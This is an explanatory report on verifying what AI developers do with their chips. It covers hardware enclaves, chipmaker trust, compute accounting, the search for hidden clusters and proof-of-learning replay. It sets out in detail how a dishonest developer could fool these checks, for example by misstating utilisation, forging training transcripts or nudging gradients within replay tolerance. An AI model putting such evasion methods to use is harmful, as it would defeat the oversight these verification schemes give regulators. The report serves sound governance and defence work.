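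Ansari compares the sealed enclosure with two other designs for measuring compute on a chip. One spreads thousands of security circuits across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1 percent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many circuits, but each would be exposed. Ansari doubts that circuits so small have room for proper defences. An enclosure can concentrate the defences in one place, but the guarantee processor then becomes a single point of failure.

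The cheapest design uses the performance counters already in the H100. Nvidia built them to find faults, and software can reach them through the firmware, so this design is the easiest for a dishonest owner to tamper with. Ansari would use the counters in the near term for domestic rules, where the companies running the chips cooperate, and keep sealed enclosures for international agreements.

### Trusting the chipmaker

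A perfect enclosure would protect the key from the developer but not from the chipmaker that created and certified it. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of enclave hardware to accept. An employee with access to the certificate system could certify a key that was never in a chip, and a government could order the chipmaker to do so.

One possible improvement is a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a chip's identity from small random differences that arise during manufacturing. The maker would then not have to generate and store a key for every chip, but the verifier would still need some reason to believe that the circuit worked as described.

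A chip factory can add a weakness that is almost impossible to see. Cankaya cites researchers who altered a chip without adding any circuitry or changing its layout. Even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Ansari considers tampering by states during design or manufacturing a more serious threat than their attacks on finished chips, because a single change at those stages can affect a whole production run.

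*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a study published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, concludes that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks carried out by neutral organisations, with the strictest reserved for the most important chips. Public chip designs would also help because anyone could search them for mistakes or hidden functions, though it would still be hard to tell whether the factory had followed them. Gloria Z points to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for the security part of a chip, and notes that some projects of this kind have reached commercial products such as Chromebooks.

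Gloria Z is nevertheless fairly hopeful, partly because companies have their own reasons to pay for better enclaves. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use them in AI products to convince customers that nobody at the company can read their data. A regulator could build on the same attestations and public software records, which would save much of the development cost. But the enclaves would have to withstand more than the corner-cutting operator that customers worry about, because a verifier may face a state with access to the data centre and influence over the chipmaker.

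### Should rivals stop looking for a chip they both trust?

Cankaya doubts that two rival states will ever agree on a processor. He recommends that researchers "strongly" reduce the priority of general-purpose processors or AI chips meant to satisfy both sides. FlexHEG is such a project, because Petrie and colleagues want its guarantee processor to be a general-purpose chip that even hostile states can accept.

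Cankaya's main evidence comes from nuclear arms control. Researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic equipment that both sides of a treaty could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. There is still no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no hidden weaknesses. Securing the processor wouldn't be enough, because the equipment that turns light in a cable into digital data also contains complicated chips. Cankaya also wants a system that can be added to existing data centres within weeks or months, which rules out waiting for a new generation of hardware.

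In Cankaya's alternative, each side uses processors that it trusts and checks the other's results, while both inspect the simple optical parts that connect them. This removes the need for processors that both sides trust, but they still need guards and inspections. A reader of the forum version, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, objected that the two sides would also need a mutually trusted way to track chips, since a state could otherwise secretly build a data centre. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but left it out of his design, saying that the solutions were more political than technical.

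*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) takes a position between that of Cankaya and that of Petrie and colleagues. It proposes narrow-purpose verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked, and suggests that this could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. The nuclear record somewhat supports this narrow focus, since the simplest chips were the ones that worked. A device that only hashes data is much easier for both sides to trust than a processor meant to enforce any rule that states might agree on later.

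Much of Cankaya's argument doesn't apply to a regulator that oversees a company in its own country. The developer already puts its models on commercial chips, so it evidently trusts them with its secrets. The regulator only needs to believe that the chipmaker won't help the developer forge reports. AI developers are among a chipmaker's best customers, so it isn't neutral. But a chipmaker caught helping one developer could face prosecution and lose the trust of all the others, so a regulator could reasonably accept the risk that it would help.

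In both cases, the developer still has physical possession of the chips. Ansari expects commercial companies to attack mainly through software, by altering firmware or disguising workloads, and thinks existing techniques can in principle deal with this. That seems optimistic for a frontier developer, which spends billions of dollars on computing and could afford the kind of laboratory that Ansari associates with states. The law is probably a stronger deterrent than the cost, because extracting keys from hundreds of chips would involve many employees in a fraud, and any of them could report it.

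A domestic regulator could also use Cankaya's system to enforce rules without risking a company's secrets, according to *If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language account that he reviewed in draft. For most domestic claims, though, commercial attestation backed by guards and surprise inspections looks like a cheaper place to start.

### How ready is the hardware?

Ansari rates each of the 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or product, and engineers could build "near-term" ones without fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to a working system. Thirteen of the mechanisms would help a verifier monitor chips or check claims about them.

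| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Currently deployable |
| Inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Recognising training from power use, network traffic and similar signs | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates; near-term if it tries to hide |
| Measuring a site's electricity use | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI |
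| Identity checks on customers who rent chips | Near-term |
| Register of chips from factory to disposal | Near-term; analysis of trade data is currently deployable |
| Checking a chip's location | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Attestation combined with renewable licences | Near-term with commercial enclaves; requires R&D to resist states |
| Attestation of AI workloads by enclaves | Requires R&D |
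| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Proofs of how a model was trained | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Training that starts only when several parties sign | Speculative |

The other seven mechanisms enforce rules. Export controls, limits on customers' access to cloud computing and controls on chipmaking equipment can be deployed now. Licences for large training runs can also be deployed now if they rely on reporting, but hardware that enforces them requires R&D. Off-switches and remote disabling also require R&D, and Ansari considers remote disabling politically speculative because few states would let another country turn off their chips. Limits on cluster size are near-term if they rely on external equipment, but speculative if chipmakers have to build them into the chips.

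These ratings are Ansari's own reading of the published literature, without a survey of experts or an independent review. When sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Enclaves get a low rating even though companies already sell them, because Ansari is rating attestation strong enough for a regulator to rely on across a large AI workload. One reason for the low rating is the lack of support for several accelerators at once. CoreWeave's planned system may soon weaken this objection, but not the one about physical attacks.

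The survey is also inconsistent about what a domestic regulator could use. Ansari rates enclave attestation as requiring R&D, but also lists it among the best tools for domestic rules and says those tools are all deployable or near-term. The R&D rating is more convincing for a whole training run. For a single test on one or two chips, a regulator could probably start with products that companies already sell.

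### When signatures grow old

A private key can become unsafe even if nobody steals it. Digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that are too hard for anyone to solve in a reasonable time. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, two very common kinds, and calculate the private key from the public one. Nobody is known to have such a computer. Post-quantum algorithms use different problems that researchers believe are too hard for quantum computers as well.

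On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to adopt quantum-resistant algorithms faster. Its warning, quoted by the news site The Block, covered firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust, the built-in keys and code on which a chip's other security checks depend. The NSA said the algorithms used for these may be difficult to update during a device's life, so a poor choice at purchase could lead to expensive replacement. New US national security purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*. Also on 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies said recent advances in AI posed no immediate and widespread threat to the cryptography now in use.

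The warning is relevant to nearly every device that could attest to AI computing. Ansari notes that if an algorithm built into an enclave's hardware becomes unsafe, the owner has to replace the hardware. The proposal for thousands of tiny security circuits has the same weakness, because it fixes elliptic-curve keys in memory that nobody can rewrite. FlexHEG's regular updates would help only in part, because the device has to check the signature on each update. If the algorithm for that check is fixed in the chip, an attacker who can forge the signature can install false firmware.

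Choosing a post-quantum algorithm today won't solve this permanently, so a chip meant to produce evidence for many years should have room for a replacement. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic announced that an unreleased Claude model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind ML-DSA, one of the new signature standards. Anthropic said this was not a practical break. The Free Press Journal reports that Christopher Peikert, one of the cryptographers who reviewed the work, said it contained no improved attack on the adopted standards. Still, Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the ability to change algorithms as a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them.

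A broken signature scheme would also cast doubt on old evidence. Suppose a developer's chip signs a report in 2027, and in 2040 an attacker learns how to calculate the chip's signing key. The attacker can then forge a report with a 2027 date and a valid signature. A verifier who sees both reports for the first time in 2040 can't tell which is genuine.

Quantum computers threaten hash commitments less than common signatures because hash commitments have no private key to calculate. To change a committed log, the developer would have to find a different log with the same hash. For SHA-256, that would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts on an ordinary computer. The best known general quantum method would reduce this to about 2¹²⁸, still far beyond anything practical. Someone could still discover a weakness in SHA-256 itself.

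Encrypted data is at greater risk than a hash. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. If a developer sends encrypted weights to an outside evaluation environment, someone who records the traffic may be able to decrypt it in ten years. Cankaya's design avoids this by keeping all confidential data, even encrypted data, inside the developer's facility.

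In his design, both sides store the hashes as they arrive and record the time themselves. A regulator could protect attestations similarly. Each day the developer would send the regulator the root of a Merkle tree of its signed reports. A report forged in 2040 with a 2027 date would not be in the tree for that date, even if its signature were valid. But if the developer had already extracted the key in 2027, it could have included forged reports in the tree from the start.

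## Can a developer prove how much compute it used, and that nothing else ran?

A signed report covers one machine and the software it loaded, but most questions about internal compute concern thousands of machines over weeks or months. Many also concern something the developer says it did not do. One chip's signed report cannot show that other chips were idle, so the developer has to prove such a claim indirectly, by accounting for what its chips did and showing that they had too little capacity left for the activity it denies.

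In what researchers call compute accounting, the developer declares each workload and gives evidence that it ran. The verifier then compares the total compute of these workloads with what the known chips could have delivered in the same period. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a data centre operator could use this method to show that its chips were too busy with other work to have carried out a large training run.

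Baker and colleagues make compute accounting part of a wider framework, in which the verifier has to check that:

- the declared workloads really ran as described, and followed the rules
- the declared clusters did no other work on a large scale
- the developer has no large clusters that it didn't declare.

They account for compute rather than data or algorithms because a large AI cluster fills a building and is hard to hide, while a dataset or an algorithm fits on a few disks. Electricity is also hard to hide, but it has too many other uses.

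### Looking for traces of one large run

An earlier paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), suggested making chips keep traces of what they trained, as a way to catch forbidden training runs without a complete account of compute use.

During training, each chip holds part of the model's weights. In Shavit's scheme, the chip's built-in software hashes that part at random moments and saves the hash where the developer can't alter it. The timing is random because a developer who knew it in advance could swap in harmless weights just before each hash. The developer keeps the weights. In Shavit's calculations, each chip saves a hash about once every ten days.

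An inspector later picks chips at random, checks each chip's serial number, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes. The developer must then produce the record of the training run behind each hash, and the verifier tests the record by replaying parts of it. If the run broke a rule, a genuine record will show this.

A large run uses many chips, and the inspector needs to find only one of them. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100 chips and secretly spends about 10²⁵ operations on a forbidden run. The run would occupy about 314 chips for a year at their rated peak. A randomly chosen chip has a 0.31 percent chance of being one of the 314. If it is, there is a 95 percent chance that it saved a hash in the past 30 days. Each inspection therefore has a probability q of about 0.003 of finding a trace, and n inspections all miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The inspector needs about 770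 inspections over the year for a 90 percent chance of catching the run. Spreading the run over a longer time on fewer chips hardly helps the developer, because the inspector then has more chances to pick each chip.

Small runs are much harder to catch. To catch a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10²³ operations, the inspector would have to check about 24,300 chips a year, nearly a quarter of the total. For a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, checking 60 chips a year would be enough. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could find runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. The estimates for catching runs apply only to runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a trace from the first half of such a run looks the same as one from a run that stopped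 before exceeding the limit.

AI chips can also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way for the chip to distinguish this from training. Until somebody finds one, some chips would have to be exempt from the scheme's monitoring. The verifier could then conclude only that no forbidden run took place on the chips the developer let it monitor. It would need an account of what the exempt chips were doing to conclude anything about them.

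### Receipts that add up

That account starts with a receipt for every workload. The receipt is a signed record that the workload ran, and it includes the amount of compute used and commitments to the inputs and outputs. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the guarantee processor sealed in with each AI chip would issue the receipts. Whenever the chip produced an intermediate result, this processor would record how many operations went into it and send the receipt with the result to the next chip. Anyone with all the receipts could trace the finished model back to its random starting weights and add up the compute.

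The verifier doesn't have to see these receipts, because the guarantee processors could combine them into one that confirms only that the total was below an agreed limit.

Adding up the operations can easily count the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 100 operations and sends its result to chips B and C, which each perform 50 more. Chip D then performs 10 operations to combine their results. The running totals at B and C are both 150, so adding them to D's 10 gives 310. The chips performed only 210 operations, but A's 100 were counted twice. To avoid this, the receipts have to identify each piece of work.

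A developer that wants to prove its model is below a limit has no reason to count any compute twice, since this would make the model look larger. But in the accounts of a whole cluster, counting 100 operations twice could hide 100 others that the chips spent on something secret. If a developer turns one base model into ten products, the compute that trained the base model belongs in the history of all ten, but should appear only once in the cluster's accounts.

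A developer could also hide compute by producing results on an undeclared cluster and loading them onto the declared chips as ordinary training data. In the receipts, the data would appear to have taken no compute to produce. Petrie and colleagues list this as an open problem but think it is probably solvable.

The developer might also delete a receipt. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip could count the receipts it has issued, in storage that only approved software can change, so the verifier could tell if any were missing. Alternatively, the chip could run with limited functions unless the verifier confirmed receiving the latest receipts. The receipts could also include chip-hours, which the verifier would compare with the time the chips were running. A developer could defeat this check by running a chip above its normal speed, so the verifier would need a way to detect that.

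All these methods depend on the chips' keys and software being secure. They are also mostly designs on paper, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge.

### One month on 10,000 chips

Suppose a developer declares a cluster of 10,000 accelerators and accounts for 30 days of its use, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly that of an H100. If the chips averaged 40 percent of this peak, a share called utilisation, the cluster performed about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations.

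| Workload | Chip-hours | Operations at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| One large training run | 4,320,000 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| AI agents and other model outputs | 1,440,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Small experiments | 1,080,000 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Unexplained | 360,000 | 5.2 × 10²³ |
| **Total** | **7,200,000** | **1.04 × 10²⁵** |

Suppose the developer claims that no training run exceeded 10²⁵ operations. The verifier has checked the declared workloads, and the largest used 6.2 × 10²⁴. Even if the unexplained 5 percent of the time had all secretly gone into that run, it would have reached only about 6.7 × 10²⁴. The verifier can therefore confirm the claim for the month without knowing how that time was used, provided that the 40 percent is right and the small experiments really were separate.

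However, the developer can't use the same accounts to prove that it trained no other model. The unexplained 5 × 10²³ operations are more than it took to train GPT-3. If 5 percent of the chip-hours went unexplained every month, a secret run could reach 10²⁵ operations after about 19 months. The verifier therefore has to add each month's unexplained operations to the total from earlier months.

The missing 360,000 chip-hours correspond to 500 chips running all month. Baker and colleagues aimed to detect activity on thousands of chips over several months, so they would accept a gap of this size. That seems reasonable for a limit on the size of training runs. But the gap would be a serious weakness if a developer claimed that its AI agents had done no research during a pause, because 500 chips could run a lot of agents.

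### How fast did the chips work?

The 40 percent utilisation in the example is an assumption, and a small error in it matters more than the missing hours. If the true utilisation was 50 percent, the cluster could have performed about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 2.6 × 10²⁴ more than at 40 percent, a difference five times the unexplained amount in the table and about as much as Google used to train its language model PaLM, according to Shavit's figures. The developer could hide this much even if it accounted for every chip-hour, because each declared workload would finish earlier than the accounts showed and the chips could run something else in the time saved.

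Using both gaps, the developer could hide about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations a month, so a secret run could reach 10²⁵ operations in just over three months. The verifier therefore has to check how fast the chips worked as well as how long they ran.

The true utilisation rate is hard to find. Baker and colleagues report that it can range from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload, the hardware and how well the programmers did their job. They say about 50 percent is already common in training, whereas Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent. These figures differ by more than the ten points that mattered so much in the example, even though both come from specialists with no reason to cheat.

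A cautious verifier could assume that the developer's code was highly efficient, and accept only the hours an efficient developer would have needed. In the example, the large training run took 4.32 million chip-hours at 40 percent efficiency. A verifier that thought 50 percent was achievable would accept 3.46 million and treat the other 860,000 as unexplained. An honest developer with mediocre code would then look as if it were cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumed efficiency on what developers achieve in practice, and perhaps helping the developer improve its code. Between rival states, such help would mean handing over technology, although they think payment could make that more acceptable.

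The comparison also depends on which operations the accounts include. During training, chips often repeat a calculation because storing the first result would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The developer may be honest, since the smaller figure counts each calculation only once. But a verifier that measures the work the chips did would find a third of it unaccounted for. A dishonest developer could falsely claim that its chips had repeated calculations, and use that third for a secret workload. The verifier could ban repetition, but that would make training much less efficient.

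A developer could also misstate which machine did which job. Suppose one server can perform 100 operations an hour on workload A or 200 on workload B, while another can perform 200 on A or 100 on B. The developer runs each workload on the server that is faster for it but declares the reverse. The work then takes half the declared time, leaving both servers free for undeclared work during the other half. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier require a reasonably efficient match between jobs and machines.

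Many of these tricks exaggerate legitimate work. In compute accounting, a cheating developer has a reason to report too much, whereas regulators usually worry that companies will report too little. The developer might claim to have run the same test twice, or submit code with pointless calculations that its chips skip. The verifier can check for duplicates fairly easily. Baker and colleagues consider the pointless calculations harder to deal with, because replaying the code would give the declared result whether or not the chips had originally done all the work. Sensors that measure power or network traffic might help narrow down what the chips did.

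### Idle chips, small jobs and rented machines

The developer in the example might say that the missing 5 percent was idle time. This is plausible because experiments often leave chips waiting, but it is also the easiest excuse for a developer hiding other computation. Petrie and colleagues say their guarantee processor could confirm that a chip was idle or offline. Without one, the verifier would need other evidence, such as readings from an electricity meter on each server.

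A training run that crashes raises a similar problem, because it may use thousands of chip-hours without leaving a result to check. The developer should therefore have to commit to a record of each failure when it happens. Otherwise, the developer could invent crashes at the end of the month to account for unexplained chip-hours.

Even an honest developer's accounts will never balance exactly. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3, which trained 1 to 2 percent faster or slower depending on the time of day. One percent of the compute in the example is about 10²³ operations. The verifier has to accept discrepancies of this kind, and a developer that knows how large a discrepancy the verifier will accept can hide that much compute.

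A developer might also hide a long training run by reporting it as a series of short ones, each starting from the weights where the last one stopped. Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that the developer generates by a known method, so that the verifier can check them. But developers often have good reasons to continue training an existing model. Receipts work better because they add the compute of earlier stages to the total for later ones.

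Receipts don't help if the developer trains several models separately and combines them afterwards. Petrie and colleagues worry about systems made of many smaller networks, each specialised in certain inputs, because every network could stay below the limit even if the complete system would have exceeded it. They expect such systems to perform worse when the parts are small, and suggest that regulators watch for many similar runs at the same time. That would produce many false alarms at an AI developer, since researchers routinely train many similar small models to compare settings.

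A developer that uses the same chips for customers and for its own research has to account for both, even if the verifier cares only about the research, because it could otherwise label secret research as customer work. Checking the customer work may require someone to keep a sample of customers' prompts, but OpenAI and Anthropic offer some customers a service that stores no data. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the prompts for only a few days, or letting large customers keep their own. They estimate that storing the data would add about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of processing it.

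The developer needs to explain any computing unrelated to AI too. It could move that work to ordinary processors or agree on a separate way of checking it. Common sense also helps in judging the explanation. Baker and colleagues, for example, would be suspicious of a major AI company that claimed to have used $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

Renting chips complicates the accounts but gives the verifier an independent source. Cloud companies usually bill by the chip-hour, so their invoices show how many hours the developer bought, but not what it did with them. If the developer rents from several companies, none of them sees the total. Baker and colleagues would require both the owners and the users of large clusters to submit declarations, so that a verifier could compare the two. A discrepancy would not show which company was at fault.

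Several owners could also each contribute a few chips to a shared secret run, so that none of their accounts showed a large gap. Shavit proposes monitoring all the owners as if they were one. This takes many more inspections, so he expects it to work only for the largest runs.

### Chips that the verifier doesn't know about

A developer's account of its compute use can prove at most that nothing else ran on the chips it covers. Suppose two developers submit identical accounts for identical clusters, with every chip-hour explained, but one also has 20,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse. The receipts, hashes and counters from the declared chips are the same in both cases, so the verifier can't tell the developers apart by examining those chips more closely. To prove that nothing else ran anywhere, a developer needs separate evidence that it has no other chips.

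A developer that wants to cheat will try to evade the weakest check. If the accounts would expose a secret run with 99 percent probability, but a search for hidden clusters would succeed only half the time, the developer will build a hidden cluster. Better accounting of the declared chips would then make no difference. The developer could also split a run between declared and hidden chips, keeping each part too small to notice. Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for each check, for example by half, to allow for this.

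The most thorough way to find undeclared chips is to track them from the factory. Shavit notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient AI training. Monitors could count the chips as they left these factories and record each change of owner in a register. Inspectors would ask owners to show them randomly chosen chips and would check the serial numbers. A company that had secretly resold its chips or moved them to another site would eventually be unable to show one that inspectors asked to see.

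A register that starts today would miss the chips already in use. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data centre chips in 2023 alone. They think states could trace many existing chips afterwards, though with difficulty. Until then, the verifier can't rule out any run small enough to fit on the untraced chips.

Location checks could make the register more reliable between inspections. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Petrie and colleagues say that such checks can usually show only which country a chip is in, although a computer close to the chip could locate it much more precisely. A slow reply proves little, since the network may have caused the delay. Location checks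 also can't find a chip missing from the register, because the verifier wouldn't know to contact it.

To find unregistered chips, the verifier has to look for the building, the supplies or the people. Satellites can photograph construction sites and detect the heat from large data centres, and electricity records may reveal an unusually large customer. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because a determined state could build a data centre underground or disguise it as another kind of facility. It could also spread the chips over many small sites, because developers are getting better at training models across several locations. Companies that make specialised data centre equipment may know about sites that satellites miss. Inspectors should also search the declared data centres, which may have hidden rooms.

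For a domestic regulator, spending may be the easiest sign of a hidden cluster to trace. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues use, the chips alone for a cluster as large as the one in the example would cost $300 million. A company would have to keep that out of its accounts and persuade its suppliers, builders and technicians to say nothing. A state can hide the spending more easily, so for states Baker and colleagues rely more on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Many people would still have to keep the secret, but a state could choose them carefully and watch them closely.

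## Can a developer prove what a training run did?

Compute accounting works only if the verifier can check that each declared workload ran as described. For a training run, the finished weights aren't enough for this check, because they are a long list of numbers and nobody can work out from them what code and data were used.

Checking a training run by repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out that a government that did this for every model would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a run by repeating only small parts of it, which is called replay.

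### Saving checkpoints and replaying some of the steps

Training starts from random weights. At each step, the computer takes a small batch of data and calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. It then moves the weights slightly in that direction. Developers save the weights at intervals, as checkpoints, so that they don't lose the whole run if it crashes.

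Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed using these checkpoints as evidence. They wanted to help the owner of a stolen model prove that it had trained the model, and to help companies check training work that they had given to outsiders. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the checkpoints, the settings, a list of the data used at each step and hashes of that data. The verifier then does the following:

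- It checks that the initial weights look like random numbers of the declared kind. If the run started from an existing model, it asks for that model's transcript too.
- It measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and picks the segments with the largest moves.
- It loads the weights from the start of each chosen segment and repeats the steps with the declared data and settings.
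- It compares the result with the next checkpoint in the transcript.

The verifier replays a segment and accepts it if d(W′, W) ≤ δ, where W′ is the set of weights from the replay, W is the set that the transcript records at the end of the segment, and δ is the tolerance. The distance d can be, for example, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the weights. Jia and colleagues replay the segments in which the weights move the most, because honest training usually takes small steps, while someone who invents a transcript to save computing has to cover the same distance in fewer, larger steps.

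The tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest replay, but much smaller than the distance between two separately trained models. To test whether such a tolerance was possible, Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier. On a scale where 1 is the distance between two separately trained models, replaying one step at a time gave an error of about 0.001. Replaying the whole run at once gave an error of 0.96, even with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order. With an error that large, the result looks like an unrelated model, so the verifier has to replay short segments. Saving one checkpoint per pass through the data was enough to keep the error well below 1, and many developers already save checkpoints that often.

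Choi and colleagues use a relative version of the rule, which makes segments with large and small moves comparable. If S is the set of weights at the start of the segment, the verifier accepts when

‖W′ − W‖ ÷ ½(‖W′ − S‖ + ‖W − S‖) < ε.

The numerator is the distance between the two results, and the denominator is the average distance the weights moved. If the weights moved by 50 units in both cases and ended up 1 unit apart, the relative error is 0.02.

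Later researchers found ways to forge such proofs. Jia and colleagues had in mind an adversary who has stolen a model and wants to fake its training history for less than the cost of training it. An AI developer hiding something from a regulator is harder to catch, because it trained the model itself and has the genuine transcript to work from. It might also be willing to spend more on a false transcript than it spent on the original run.

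### Letting the data decide the starting point

Choi and colleagues try to stop any computationally feasible cheat, including one that takes more compute than the training did. They consider two known ways to build a false transcript that ends in the right weights. The developer can choose "random" initial weights that are already close to the final ones, because the statistical check on the initial weights is loose enough to allow this. Or it can invent or reorder training data so that each step moves the weights where the developer wants them.

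Their defence takes both choices away from the developer. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset, joins the hashes together with a number r of its own choosing, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

H is the hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the items of data, and ∘ joins two strings end to end. The result s is a seed, a number that fixes the output of a publicly known random number generator, which sets both the initial weights and the order in which the model sees the data. The number r lets an honest developer train on the same data several times from different starting points.

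Any change to the data changes the seed, and therefore all the initial weights and the entire order of the data. The developer has to fix the data before it knows either, so it can't tailor the data to the weights. It could keep trying new values of r, but each one gives an unrelated starting point. Choi and colleagues argue that finding a useful one would take an impractical number of attempts for ordinary large networks. They call this argument informal and acknowledge exceptions, such as single-layer models, which end up with nearly the same weights whatever their initial weights were.

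The verifier needs only the hashes of the data to recompute the seed, so this part of the check doesn't reveal the data.

### Models briefly remember what they have just seen

Replay is too expensive for every segment, so Choi and colleagues looked for a cheaper test. They found that a language model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it, and that this advantage then fades. They measure it as

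M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen data) − (loss on d),

where loss is the size of the model's prediction errors and d is one item of training data. If the developer declares that it used certain documents between checkpoints 6 and 7, M should jump for those documents between the two checkpoints. The unseen data comes from the end of the random order, so the developer can't choose it.

Most of the experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Choi and colleagues trained it on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, 18 in all. They also tested public checkpoints of the Pythia models, which have up to 1 billion parameters. The effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the steps become smaller. They then tried several ways to cheat:

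- **Gluing.** The developer joins the beginning of one run to the end of another. The weights jump at the join, and the checkpoints after it show no memory of the data from before it.
- **Interpolation.** The developer hides the jump by inventing checkpoints in between. The invented checkpoints can make the model's progress look smooth, but they show no memory of the declared data.
- **Subtraction.** The developer skips some of the declared data. A test on 1 percent of the data could tell honest segments from ones in which the developer had skipped as little as 5 percent.
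- **Addition.** The developer trains on extra data that it doesn't declare. The memory test can't detect this, because the verifier doesn't know which data to test.

For claims about internal compute, the most important cheat to detect is secretly adding training data, because a developer is more likely to hide training than to invent it. Choi and colleagues added 5 percent computer code to one segment of web text in one test, and 50 percent more web text in another. Both times, the weights moved unusually far during that segment, and replaying it confirmed the cheat. If a developer adds data throughout the run, replaying a few random segments should catch it. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest addition in a small number of segments.

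The new tests take about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original run. For each segment, the verifier calculates the loss on four samples, each the size of 1 percent of the segment's data. Calculating the loss takes about a third as much computing as training on the same data. Replaying one of the 18 segments of the GPT-2 run would add another 5.6 percent.

The method can't show that a developer left a single copyrighted book out of the training data, or that it didn't plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training data during training and the developer can't hash that data in advance. It therefore couldn't have proved much about the kind of training OpenAI paused in 2026.

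### Why an honest replay gives a different answer

A computer stores decimal numbers with a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of the operations can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

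AI chips keep more digits but add up enormous numbers of terms, and they divide the work in whatever way is fastest. The order of addition can change with the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests the chip is handling at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which researchers gave one large language model the same input 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, even though the software always chose the most likely next token. In training, each step starts from the slightly different weights produced by the previous step, so the differences build up. That is why Jia and colleagues' replay of a whole run diverged so far from the original.

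The verifier has to accept any result that an honest developer's hardware might produce. A dishonest developer can therefore change the weights however it chooses within that tolerance.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how much harm such a change could do. They found inputs that a model only narrowly classified or completed correctly. At each training step, they altered the gradient slightly to push the model towards a chosen wrong answer, making the alteration as large as it could be without failing the verifier's check. The table shows the percentage of these inputs on which the model changed to the wrong answer. In the first three rows, the verifier compared weights by their total distance, much as in proof-of-learning. In the last row, it used the paper's own method.

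| | 1 step per replay | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 (images), comparing weights | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B (language model), comparing weights | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| BERT-large (text classifier), comparing weights | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| All three models, comparing gradients | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Longer segments reduce the storage and checking required, but they need a larger tolerance, which leaves more room for cheating. A similar attack hardly changed the model's overall test scores, so ordinary benchmarks would not have exposed it.

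The memory test did no better than no check at all, with 86 percent of the attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeding in both cases. This is unsurprising, because the model had trained on all the declared data. The comparison is also a little unfair to Choi and colleagues, whose full procedure includes replay. Su and colleagues built their own simplified versions of the rival checks and probably put less effort into tuning them than into tuning their own check.

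### Making the arithmetic repeatable

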